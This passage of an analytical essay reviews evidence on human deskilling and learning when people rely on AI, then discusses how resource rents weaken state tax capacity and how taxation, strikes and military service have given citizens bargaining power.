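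The two results may be compatible. The range of uncertainty for the experienced Norwegians still includes a fall to about 23%, and the Norwegian measure excludes the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as an early signal from a single study, not an established effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another set of colonoscopy data, is more optimistic.

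Research on pilots covers a longer period of use, though it concerns ordinary automation rather than AI. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off its automatic systems one after another. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and noticing when an instrument had failed. Their manual skills had lasted better than their habit of thinking ahead, and chatbots and coding assistants also take over that kind of thinking.

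### Learners who never become good

There is better evidence on missed learning, because researchers can randomly assign students to use AI or not. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the most influential trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They first circulated it as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. The second used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The third used a version of GPT-4 that drew on teachers' advice to give hints instead of answers.

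Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that the plain-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, while the hint group scored about the same as the textbook group. The hint-giving design prevented the harm but did not raise test scores, despite that group's much better practice results, so performance with an AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned.

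In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python every week. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them knew. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67% (InfoQ, 2026), with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

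Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference largely to mistakes. People without AI ran into more errors and learned how the library behaved by fixing them. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Despite this experience, participants who used AI learned less about the new library.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured memory over a longer period in an experiment with 55 programming students. Students with AI finished one task in about half the time, but two days later 41% of them could not recall a single line of the code they had handed in, compared with 4% of those who had worked alone. People can be expected to forget code they did not write, and a student may understand a program without remembering its exact wording. The result matters more if the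 student will later have to repair the code.

Working programmers report a similar shift in what they practise. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation, stepping through code to find bugs and learning new languages, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported no real change in how often they found and fixed bugs. They may be keeping up their output while doing less of the work that teaches them to manage without help, but a survey of impressions cannot show that their skills have declined.

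### AI tutors with opposite results

A much larger trial found that pupils learned more with AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes spent about half their lessons working in pairs with Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode designed to guide pupils towards answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro when it came out. Teachers set the aims, wrote the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards.

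Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in ordinary classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils who were already strong gained most. The trial compared a package of devices, pair work, planned lessons and AI with normal teaching in schools short of qualified teachers, so its results don't separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the package.

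*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the opposite result from an autumn 2025 trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors' classes got a tutor built on GPT-4o that drew on their own course materials. Where classes in the same course could be compared, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate is less certain.

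Students with the tutor also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Nearly three quarters of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for comments on their own work. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. However, the trial assigned the tutor by instructor, and with only 30 instructors, differences in how harshly they grade could have affected the results. Final grades also count missed coursework, so they may reflect effort as well as knowledge.

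*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial so far, avoided the second problem by using exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper. It covered 7,200 students in applied science and mathematics courses between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, such as practice questions, simulated clients for students to interview, or coaches that answered a question with another question. Exam scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations compared with classes that had to wait a term for the AI. The researchers included Bastani and her co-author Alp Sungu, whose Turkish trial had done much to spread the worry about AI and learning.

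Li and colleagues attribute the result to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. This is plausible, but the Maryland instructors also chose the materials for their tutor and whether it should teach directly or coach. Instructors who volunteer to invent something for their students may also be better than the average lecturer at using it. The trial was too small to show which of the many designs worked.

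So AI does not necessarily make learners worse. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers on AI and schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20, pupils made clear gains while they had access to AI, but results were mixed once they no longer had it. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which the Turkish trial used. They could be better tutors, but they can also do much more of a student's work.

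### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their AI group and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
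| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the task scored about 67% on the quiz, the average for the group without it. Those who asked only about concepts took hardly any longer than those who had the AI do the work. But the groups were very small. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked how a library works might have done well on the quiz anyway.

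The Turkish trial is more convincing on this point because it randomly assigned pupils to get either hints or answers. Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that an AI tutor helped 334 university students prepare for an exam without making them read less. In all these cases, learners still did the part of the task they were meant to learn.

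Getting people to use AI in this way is difficult when an easier way is available. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the teaching charity Khan Academy, coaches pupils instead of giving them answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year trial of the tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that pupils seldom used it and that gains were small, about what the charity's exercises achieve without AI. In early trial runs of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

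Students and programmers today have a reason to resist relying on AI, since they will face exams and job interviews. If AI provided for people, that reason would weaken, because few employers would pay for the skill. Schools could still require unaided work, as they do with handwriting and mental arithmetic, but pupils would be practising skills that are mainly useful if the AI breaks down, which may never happen.

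### From months to generations

None of these experiments measured the loss of a trade, and their combined results would not predict one. A doctor who finds fewer growths after three months with AI is still a doctor and can improve with practice, while a trade could disappear even if no individual got worse.

Suppose a trade has 1,000 members, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. Each year 25 people retire and 25 beginners replace them. Then AI takes over the work and beginners stop joining. The remaining members stay in perfect practice, so a test of their skills would never find a problem. But after 20 years only 500 members are left, and after 30 years there are 250, all over 55. If the country then resumed training and each veteran taught two beginners, it could have 500 new practitioners within a few years. If it waited another ten years, nobody would be left to teach them.

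A small intake of beginners could keep the skill alive. By the same arithmetic, if a tenth of the usual number kept joining, the trade would settle at about 100 members, enough to train others in an emergency. But they would need real work to practise on, and if they only supervised machines, they might not be able to teach much.

Written instructions help less than one might expect. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons agency needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency did learn to make Fogbank again, but only after long delays and spending tens of millions of dollars, even though the country was rich, had plenty of other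 chemists and faced no emergency. Its engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that the first makers hadn't realized was important.

AI might make such recoveries easier. A model that can do a job may also be able to teach it, and the results from Sierra Leone suggest that it could teach people who have few human teachers. That would help a society that chose to return work from AI to people. If people instead lost access to AI, they would lose this teaching too, unless they had kept copies of the model that they could run themselves.

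Teachers may also lose some of their skill first. Sungu and colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a Turkish chain of private schools in 2025. Sungu told FutureEd, a think tank, that teachers seemed to use AI to replace their own work on lessons and homework rather than to improve it. Barshay (2026) reported in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that their pupils could learn less and felt less motivated. If this spread, a generation could be taught less well, even in subjects people still wanted to learn.

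Almost everyone in the studies of professionals learned their trade before AI could do it. The Polish doctors had practised for decades, and most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had started coding well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If a function were lost today, these people would be the ones to rebuild it. Most of them will have retired by the 2060s, and how much their successors can do unaided depends on the training decisions schools and employers are making now.

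## How income from rents affects a state's ability to tax and administer

A government can also lose skills it stops using. Tax officials know who runs a business, roughly what it earns and how to collect from reluctant owners. If the government stops collecting, the records go out of date and the officials retire or move to other work.

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to assess and collect taxes from a broad range of people and businesses. It depends on registers, trained staff, courts and a public that mostly pays without resistance. A government can have more fiscal capacity than it uses. For example, Switzerland could raise much more tax next year if its voters agreed. A government with no record of what people earn could not do so, even if it badly needed the money.

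The registers and offices that a state uses to collect taxes also serve other purposes. A land tax requires a record of who owns each plot, and that record also helps courts settle disputes and towns rebuild after earthquakes. In March 2020 the British government promised to pay most of the wages of workers sent home because of the pandemic. Employers already reported wages to the tax authority, so officials could check claims against those reports, and the scheme opened within about a month. Togo, where few people are on a payroll, had to find poor households through its voter register and later mobile-phone records.

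Togo's scheme reached many people, so a state can build a useful register without taxation. Oil states also register their citizens to give them money. Saudi Arabia, for example, registered around ten million people for household payments in 2017. But people come forward to receive a payment, so a state that only hands out money gets less practice at finding people who don't want to be found.

### The decision to invest in tax capacity

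In *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat fiscal capacity as an investment. The government pays for it now and gets revenue from it later, and it keeps building until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. A simplified version of their condition is

c(T) = B × (λ − 1)

Here T is the percentage of national income that the state can collect. The yearly cost of the last percentage point is c(T), which rises with T because street traders are harder to tax than large employers. B is the revenue from that point. The value of public funds, λ (lambda), is how much the government values a dollar in the treasury relative to a dollar left with taxpayers. The formula subtracts 1 because taxpayers lose each dollar that the treasury gains.

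Rents lower λ, the value of an extra dollar of public spending. A government with little money spends it on the most urgent needs, so its next dollar might pay for vaccines. If oil revenue already pays for the vaccines, the next dollar goes to something less useful, and the government has less reason to tax people for it.

Suppose each percentage point of tax brings in $1 billion a year. The first point costs $50 million a year to set up and maintain, the second costs $100 million, and so on. If λ is 2, the revenue from each point is worth $1 billion more to the government than to taxpayers, so the government stops at 20%, where the last point costs $1 billion. If oil income lowers λ to 1.3, the difference falls to $300 million and the government stops at 6%.

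If the oil income then ends, the government will want to collect 20% but will manage only 6% until it has rebuilt its registers and trained new staff. A far-sighted government that saw an even chance of losing the oil income would plan for an average λ of 1.65 and build enough capacity to collect 13%. The extra capacity is insurance against that loss, so a ruler who expects to leave power before the oil income ends has little reason to pay for it.

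Income from rents could weaken a country's tax office whether its rulers mean well or want to avoid accountability. Alexander James found in 2015 that for each extra dollar of resource revenue, American states collected 25 cents less from other sources, spent 43 cents more and saved 32 cents. He thinks a government that cared about its citizens would do much the same. Eoin McGuirk, who used household surveys from 15 African countries, suspects that rulers enforce taxes less strictly so that citizens will demand less accountability.

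### Saudi Arabia from the oil boom to value added tax

Saudi Arabia gave up most of its taxes in the 1970s and began taxing again four decades later. The political scientist Kiren Aziz Chaudhry used Saudi archives to study the first part of this history in *The price of wealth* (1989). In the 1930s the king had set uniform tax rates for the whole country and paid tax collectors salaries instead of letting them keep a percentage. A royal decree of about 1956, *Collection of Zakat from All Saudi Subjects Equally*, covered zakat, the religious levy that Muslims owe on their wealth.

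According to Chaudhry, zakat and income tax supplied 47% of government revenue in 1952 and 8% in 1971. By 1978 all taxes, fees and customs duties together supplied 1.6%. But most of the 1952 revenue from zakat and income tax probably came from Aramco, the American-owned company that produced the oil. In the 1952–53 budget, reproduced in *The Saudi budgets from 1947 to 1998* (2025), officials counted income tax as part of oil income. Income tax was more than sixty times as large as zakat and property tax combined. The International Monetary Fund economists Hitti and Abed (1974) reported that oil already provided about 90% of budget revenue in 1972. So the oil boom that began in 1973 ended a tax system that had never raised much from ordinary Saudis.

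The government dismantled even this small system between 1973 and 1976. It told Saudis to give their zakat directly to poor relatives, and withdrew municipal taxes, road taxes and other fees. The customs department kept its staff but brought in little revenue. According to figures officials gave Chaudhry, it raised 450 million riyals between 1974 and 1985 and cost 30.3 billion to run.

When oil income fell sharply in the 1980s, the government tried to tax again. It raised the yearly fee for a post office box from 25 to 300 riyals and brought back the road tax. In 1985 it ordered the full collection of zakat. Merchants cited Islamic law, under which zakat is due only on profits kept for a full year. The government also told employers to pay their share of workers' social insurance, but repealed the rule in 1986 without ever applying it.

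Chaudhry blames these failures on the merchants whom the state had made rich through contracts and subsidies, and who now had enough influence to block the state. She compares them with merchants in North Yemen, where the boom money came from migrants who sent their wages home. Tax collection declined there too, although the money went to families and not to the state. But Yemen's merchants owed little of their wealth to the government and had fewer allies in it, and the government imposed harsh austerity on them when the boom ended. The comparison suggests that a boom of either kind can weaken tax collection, and that a state's chances of rebuilding it depend on who gained from the boom.

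The best-known failure was the income tax on foreigners that King Fahd announced in January 1988. The top rate was 30%, on salaries above 66,000 riyals ($17,600) a year, and foreign companies were to pay up to 45%. The government faced a deficit of 36 billion riyals in a budget of 141 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia Cancels Plan to Tax Foreigners*. The medical staff of the country's leading hospital threatened to resign together. The king withdrew the tax on foreign workers two days after announcing it, and two weeks later he also dropped planned surcharges on public utilities, as MEES reported in *King Fahd Suspends more Austerity Measures* (1988).

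Saudi Arabia's 1988 plan to tax foreign workers gives little evidence of how skilled its tax office was, because the plan failed before anyone had to collect anything. The workers had no vote, but they could leave, and the country did not have enough doctors and engineers of its own to replace them. Its reliance on their skills had made them harder to tax.

The government borrowed to cover its deficits instead. Prokop (1999), in *Political economy of fiscal crisis in a rentier state*, argues that this let it put off renegotiating what the state and its citizens owed each other. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in 2002 officials were again studying a tax on foreigners, while the finance minister ruled out taxing the income of Saudis.

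Saudi Arabia began to rely more on taxes after the oil price fell in 2014. It agreed with its Gulf neighbours on a value added tax, which businesses charge on their sales and pass on to the government after deducting the tax on their own purchases. The government reorganised and renamed its tax department, and advisers expected businesses to get 12 to 18 months to prepare, according to Oxford Business Group's *Steady evolution*. The tax began in January 2018 at 5%. When the pandemic cut oil income again in 2020, the government tripled the rate to 15% with less than two months' notice. Krane and Ulrichsen write in *The ‘New’ Saudi Arabia, Where Taxes Triple and Benefits Get Cut* that the increase was part of a $27 billion austerity package that citizens would once have thought impossible. By 2023 taxes supplied more than a quarter of government revenue.

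A state can therefore rebuild a tax system fairly quickly once it decides to. More than thirty years passed between the first attempts and the new tax, but preparing it took only about two years. Most of the delay was political. But the conditions were unusually good. The government had more than $700 billion in foreign reserves when the oil price fell, and it could hire foreign accountants and copy a tax that over a hundred countries had already tried. A state that had to rebuild during a collapse, without money or outside help, would find it much harder.

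Saudi Arabia's tax system is also incomplete. The country did not tax wages when value added tax began, according to Oxford Business Group's *Updated legislation guides zakat and taxpayers in navigating Saudi Arabia's regulatory framework*, and the investment ministry's *Tax Laws and Regulations in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists no tax on wages among the main taxes. Businesses do most of the work of collecting value added tax, so officials need to know what shops sell but not what each household earns. Much of the revenue is also oil money returning to the treasury. When a civil servant whose salary comes from oil buys a car, the government collects 15% on top of the price, but it would lose that tax if it could no longer pay the salary.

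### Tests across many countries

Masi, Savoia and Sen (2020), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, tested whether resource wealth weakened tax systems in 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. They measured fiscal capacity as the share of a country's non-resource tax revenue that came from taxes on income and profits, because these are harder to collect than customs duties. They used country fixed effects and scored from 0 to 6 how far parliaments, courts and other bodies could restrain the ruler. A revised version by Masi and colleagues appeared in 2024 with the same main result.

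Where little restrained the ruler, each extra percentage point of national wealth in oil, gas, coal or minerals was associated with a 0.61-point fall in the income-tax share. At a score of 4 for restraints on the ruler, the estimated effect was almost zero. Wealth in farmland and forests had no clear effect at any score, perhaps because rulers find it harder to seize. The result held after excluding members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, whose production can affect the world oil price.

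The effect is small in practice because resource wealth within a typical country moved by only two or three points over the period. Even under an unrestrained ruler, a change of that size would lower the income-tax share, which averaged 30%, by less than two points. An earlier study of about 30 oil and gas producers by Bornhorst and colleagues, which Masi and colleagues cite, found that each extra dollar of oil and gas revenue reduced other domestic revenue by 19 cents. Both effects are far smaller than the Saudi abolition of taxes, which followed a much larger windfall.

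Masi and colleagues also compared the quality of tax administration in 44 countries. Among countries whose rulers faced few restraints, those with more resource wealth tended to have worse taxpayer registers, weaker penalties for evasion and less workable appeals. Administrative quality matters more directly for recovery than revenue does, but this evidence comes from a single comparison of few countries and doesn't show how each one changed over time. Another study they cite, by Oliver Morrissey and colleagues, found that natural disasters and trade shocks reduced government revenue more in countries that relied on natural resources, so these countries may have the least money when they need to rebuild.

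In *The VAT Paradox in Resource Dependent Economies*, Arezki, Van Der Ploeg and colleagues (2025) followed countries before and after they adopted a value added tax. They compared the quarter of countries that had relied most on resource exports in the early 1980s with the quarter that had relied least. After adoption, tax revenue outside the resource sector rose steadily in the least reliant countries but stayed roughly flat in the most reliant. Arezki and colleagues describe the 'roughly flat' result as lower revenue, but their estimates are closer to no change.

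Arezki and colleagues think the design of value added tax explains much of this. The tax exempts exports, and exporters can reclaim what they paid on their purchases. A mining company that buys $100 million of machinery at a 15% rate gets $15 million back if it sells all its ore abroad. The older sales taxes gave no such refund, so a country with many mines could lose about as much revenue as it gained by switching to value added tax. Saudi Arabia had hardly any sales tax to replace, which may be one reason its revenue rose. If this explanation is right, some resource exporters collect little because they adopted an unsuitable tax, and their officials may be competent.

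### Weak states that turn to oil

Victor Menaldo argues in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak states come to rely on oil, rather than oil making states weak. Geology determines where oil is, but governments decide who may look for it and on what terms. A ruler who cannot tax needs other revenue, and a foreign oil company will pay in advance. A government with a good tax office can wait or demand more. If Menaldo is right, researchers would find oil and poor tax collection together even if oil had done no damage.

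The beginning of the Saudi oil industry fits this account well. In the early 1930s the kingdom's revenue came largely from customs duties and fees from pilgrims to Mecca, and the Depression had drastically cut the number of pilgrims. Because he was short of revenue, the king granted an American company the right to look for oil in 1933 in return for a loan in gold. No one found oil in the kingdom until years later.

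Menaldo's account does not explain why the government then withdrew its taxes between 1973 and 1976, as the price of oil soared, since its tax administration had not suddenly become worse. Both explanations can be true, because a weak state may turn to oil when it cannot tax, and then have less reason to learn how. Masi and colleagues' fixed effects answer only part of Menaldo's objection. Like Gylfason in his work on schooling, they measured resources as a share of national wealth, and bad government can raise that share by ruining the rest of the economy.

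The dispute matters most for countries that already tax well. If Menaldo is entirely right, such a country could receive a large new rent and keep its tax system. According to Besley and Persson, it would be tempted to neglect that system, though a parliament that insisted on spending the money usefully would counter the temptation by keeping the value of public funds high. The finding that restrained rulers do not let their tax systems decline fits either view.

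### Efficient companies in inefficient states

Steffen Hertog pointed out in *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010) that several Gulf monarchies own profitable and well-managed companies. This suggests that rents don't make governments incompetent in general, since state companies are often badly run even in countries without oil. One of his examples is SABIC, a chemicals company that the Saudi government founded in 1976, the year it finished withdrawing its municipal taxes and fees.

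Hertog attributes this to the rulers' freedom to choose capable managers, protect them from the ministries and let them refuse to hire people who merely needed a job. These states also had no history of mass political movements that treated state companies as a way to share out wealth. In Kuwait, where the ruling family had to bargain with an elected parliament and organised interests, state companies did less well. The restraints on rulers that seem to protect a tax system may therefore make it harder to shield a state company from politics.

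These companies show that a rentier state can build capacity where its rulers want it, as Besley and Persson's reasoning would suggest. They can also recover quickly from damage. When drones and missiles hit Aramco's plant at Abqaiq in September 2019 and stopped about half of Saudi oil production, the company restored its output within weeks.

But a company that pumps oil or makes plastics does not need to know who lives on each street or persuade millions of people to cooperate. Ordinary administration in the same country could be much worse. In 2009, floods killed more than a hundred people in Jeddah, the second-largest Saudi city. Many residents blamed officials who had let people build in the path of the water and had never provided proper drains. After the city flooded again in 2011, the king gave the drainage work to Aramco.

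## Why taxation, work and military service give citizens bargaining power

Citizens' bargaining power depends on how much a ruler needs their taxes, work or military service, and the threat to withhold them must be believable. Strikers lose their wages, and someone who is alone in refusing to pay tax may go to prison, so citizens have little power unless many of them can act together and endure the consequences for long enough.

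### Taxes and the ease of moving wealth

Suppose taxes on work supply 50% of a government's revenue and every worker pays the same amount. If 20% of workers refuse to pay, the government loses 10% of its revenue and may have to cut salaries or borrow. If taxes on work supply only 10% of revenue, the same refusal loses the government 2%, which many governments would hardly notice. In that case, every worker would have to refuse for the government to lose 10% of its revenue.

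People rarely refuse openly to pay tax, partly because most governments make employers deduct income tax before they pay wages. More often, people move or hide their wealth. Bates and Lien (1985) built a model of bargaining on this behavior in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In a simplified version, a ruler wants both revenue and control over policy, such as whether to fight a war. The ruler collects a share of only the wealth that tax collectors can reach, and owners put more of their wealth out of reach when they dislike the policy. Merchants can do this by sending their silver abroad, an option landowners don't have with their fields.

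Suppose landowners and merchants each have £100,000 and the king taxes both at 20%. The landowners pay £20,000 whatever he does, so he gains no revenue by giving way to them. If he fights a war that the merchants oppose, they hide half of their wealth and pay £10,000. If he gives up the war, they hide only a tenth and pay £18,000. Giving way to the merchants therefore earns him £8,000, so he gives up the war if he values it at £5,000.

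A king with plenty of other income might decide differently. If silver mines made him so rich that an extra pound was worth only half as much to him, the merchants' £8,000 would be worth only as much to him as £4,000 was before, and he would fight. The same fall in the value of public funds weakens a government's interest in its tax office.

In Bates and Lien's model, influence goes to people who can move their wealth elsewhere, and they are seldom the majority. Bates and Lien present the model as explaining democracy's limitations as well as its origins. A nurse whose employer reports her salary can hide very little of it, so a government has less reason to please her than to please an investor who pays the same tax. An AI company that could move its operations abroad would have the same kind of leverage as merchants with movable wealth. A government that relied on taxing AI profits might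 therefore try as hard as any other to please its taxpayers, but those taxpayers would be a few firms.

### England before and after 1688

The best-known historical case is England's Glorious Revolution, which *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains as a bargain over money. The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, regularly spent more than they could raise without Parliament. Parliament would grant taxes only in return for limits on royal power, so the kings sold land and monopolies instead, and demanded "forced loans" that they repaid years late. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. In the 1630s new customs duties almost allowed Charles I to manage without Parliament altogether.

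In 1688 Parliament's supporters removed James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. It took firm control of new taxes, limited the Crown's other income and soon won the right to audit spending. In return it gave William enough revenue for a major war against France. North and Weingast argue that the settlement held without an outside enforcer because the king needed Parliament's money and knew that two kings who defied Parliament had lost their thrones.

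Lenders evidently believed that the new government would repay them. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. This is good evidence that the settlement was credible, but weaker evidence that control of taxes was enough to produce it. North and Weingast doubt that the opposition to Charles I would have succeeded if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. The settlement mainly protected people with property, and most of the population could not vote.

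North and Weingast describe an older pattern that is closer to the worry about windfall revenue. Medieval kings usually repaid their lenders, but several stopped once a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

### Strikes in coal and oil

Workers have the most power where many other activities depend on their work. By the late nineteenth century, factories, trains and power stations in the industrial countries ran mostly on coal. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that this gave miners, railwaymen and dockers a power that no earlier workers had. Coal travelled along a few railways and canals, so a fairly small number of people could stop it. Miners also worked in pairs underground, made many of their own decisions and were ready to defend that freedom. Between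 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries.

Mitchell thinks that fear of strikes in mines and railways helped to push industrialists and their allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage. After a wave of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labour reforms. In the United States, the Rockefeller family hired the Canadian Mackenzie King to improve its labour relations after a massacre of striking miners at one of its companies in 1914. King warned that a stoppage of mines and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later became Canada's prime minister and the architect of its welfare state.

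Mitchell argues that oil workers had less power than coal miners. Oil needs fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labour of moving fuel, and a company could send its tankers to another port if a strike closed one. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down a vital pumping station for two weeks. The company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food, and police trapped them when they marched on Baghdad. Mitchell also says that American planners helped convert post-war Europe from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

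The geographer Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, criticises the longer version of this argument in Mitchell's 2011 book. He points out that strikes by Mexican oil workers in the 1930s ended in the nationalisation of the industry. He also asks why governments could use the same pipelines to cut off oil if workers could not. Labban thinks Mitchell gives too much weight to the physical properties of fuels and too little to parties, newspapers and political organisation. Events in Iran support him. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to well under one million, as part of a mass movement that drove out the shah within weeks.

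Two British coal disputes show how much a strike's power depends on the government's alternatives. In early 1974 action by coal miners had reduced much of industry to a three-day week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost office. In 1984 the miners went on strike again, stayed out for almost a year and lost. Britain still needed coal, but the government had built up large stocks at power stations and burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. As a result, the country could manage without most of the miners for longer than they could go without wages.

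### Soldiers and the vote

Rulers who fight large wars need large armies, and people have often demanded the vote in return for serving. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave most men the vote in 1909. In Britain, about two in five men could not vote in parliamentary elections before the First World War. A 1918 law gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. It also barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

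Conscription does not always lead to the vote. Russia made men of every class liable for military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to fight. Even in Britain and Sweden, the effect of military service is hard to separate from other pressures. The British reform passed a few months after the Russian Revolution, when European governments had other reasons to fear their workers.

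Soldiers also have power because they can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on demonstrators mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within a week. But a ruler can sometimes find other soldiers who will obey. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and sent in other troops. Bahrain had recruited many of its police abroad, and police with no relatives among the protesters have less reason to side with them. Bahrain's government survived a mass uprising in 2011 with the help of forces from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

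### When the threat of revolt brings concessions

A ruling elite that fears a revolt could simply pay people to stay at home, so it is not obvious why it would ever give them the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer an explanation in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Let θ (theta) be the elite's share of national income and μ (mu) the share of income that a revolution would destroy. In the simplest version of their model, citizens who revolt take everything that is left, so they gain by revolting if

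θ > μ

Suppose national income is 100, of which the elite gets 60 and the citizens get 40. A revolution would destroy 30 and leave the citizens with 70. The elite could prevent it by giving them another 30 every year, but citizens can organise a revolt only in unusual times, such as a depression or a lost war. The citizens know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed.

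Suppose citizens earn 40, the elite earns 60, and citizens can threaten revolt in only one year out of four. Even if the elite gave up its whole income in those years, the citizens' average income would rise only to 40 + 60 ÷ 4, or 55. They would get 70 from a revolution, so a promise of payments will not prevent one. Giving them the vote might, because they could then also set taxes in years when they cannot threaten revolt.

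Surprisingly, the model implies that the elite could satisfy citizens without giving up power if citizens could threaten revolt in three years out of four, because payments in those years could raise the citizens' average to as much as 85. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested in an earlier article that this is why imperial Germany, with its well-organised labour movement, got social insurance before full democracy.

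There is some evidence that fear of revolt matters. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies closer to the Swing riots of 1830–31, in which farm workers burned ricks and broke threshing machines, were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain Britain's nineteenth-century reforms differently. They argue that part of the elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend more on public works, such as clean water, and less on favours to a few.

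A ruler can also learn from revolts he does not fear losing to. In *No Taxation without Administration*, Slantchev and Kravitz model a king who can tax as he likes but does not know how much wealth his subjects have. If they rebel even though they are almost certain to fail, he has good evidence that the tax is too heavy, and he may lower it. He would learn much less from their rebellion if he already had accurate records of their wealth.

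AI provision could raise both sides of Acemoglu and Robinson's inequality. If the owners of AI received most of a country's income, θ would be high and citizens would have more to gain from revolt. But if a revolt was likely to destroy the machines that fed everyone, μ would also be high. In the example, citizens would no longer gain by revolting once the damage exceeded 60. The simple model also assumes that a revolution succeeds, which might not be true if the police were automated.

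### Whether taxation created parliaments

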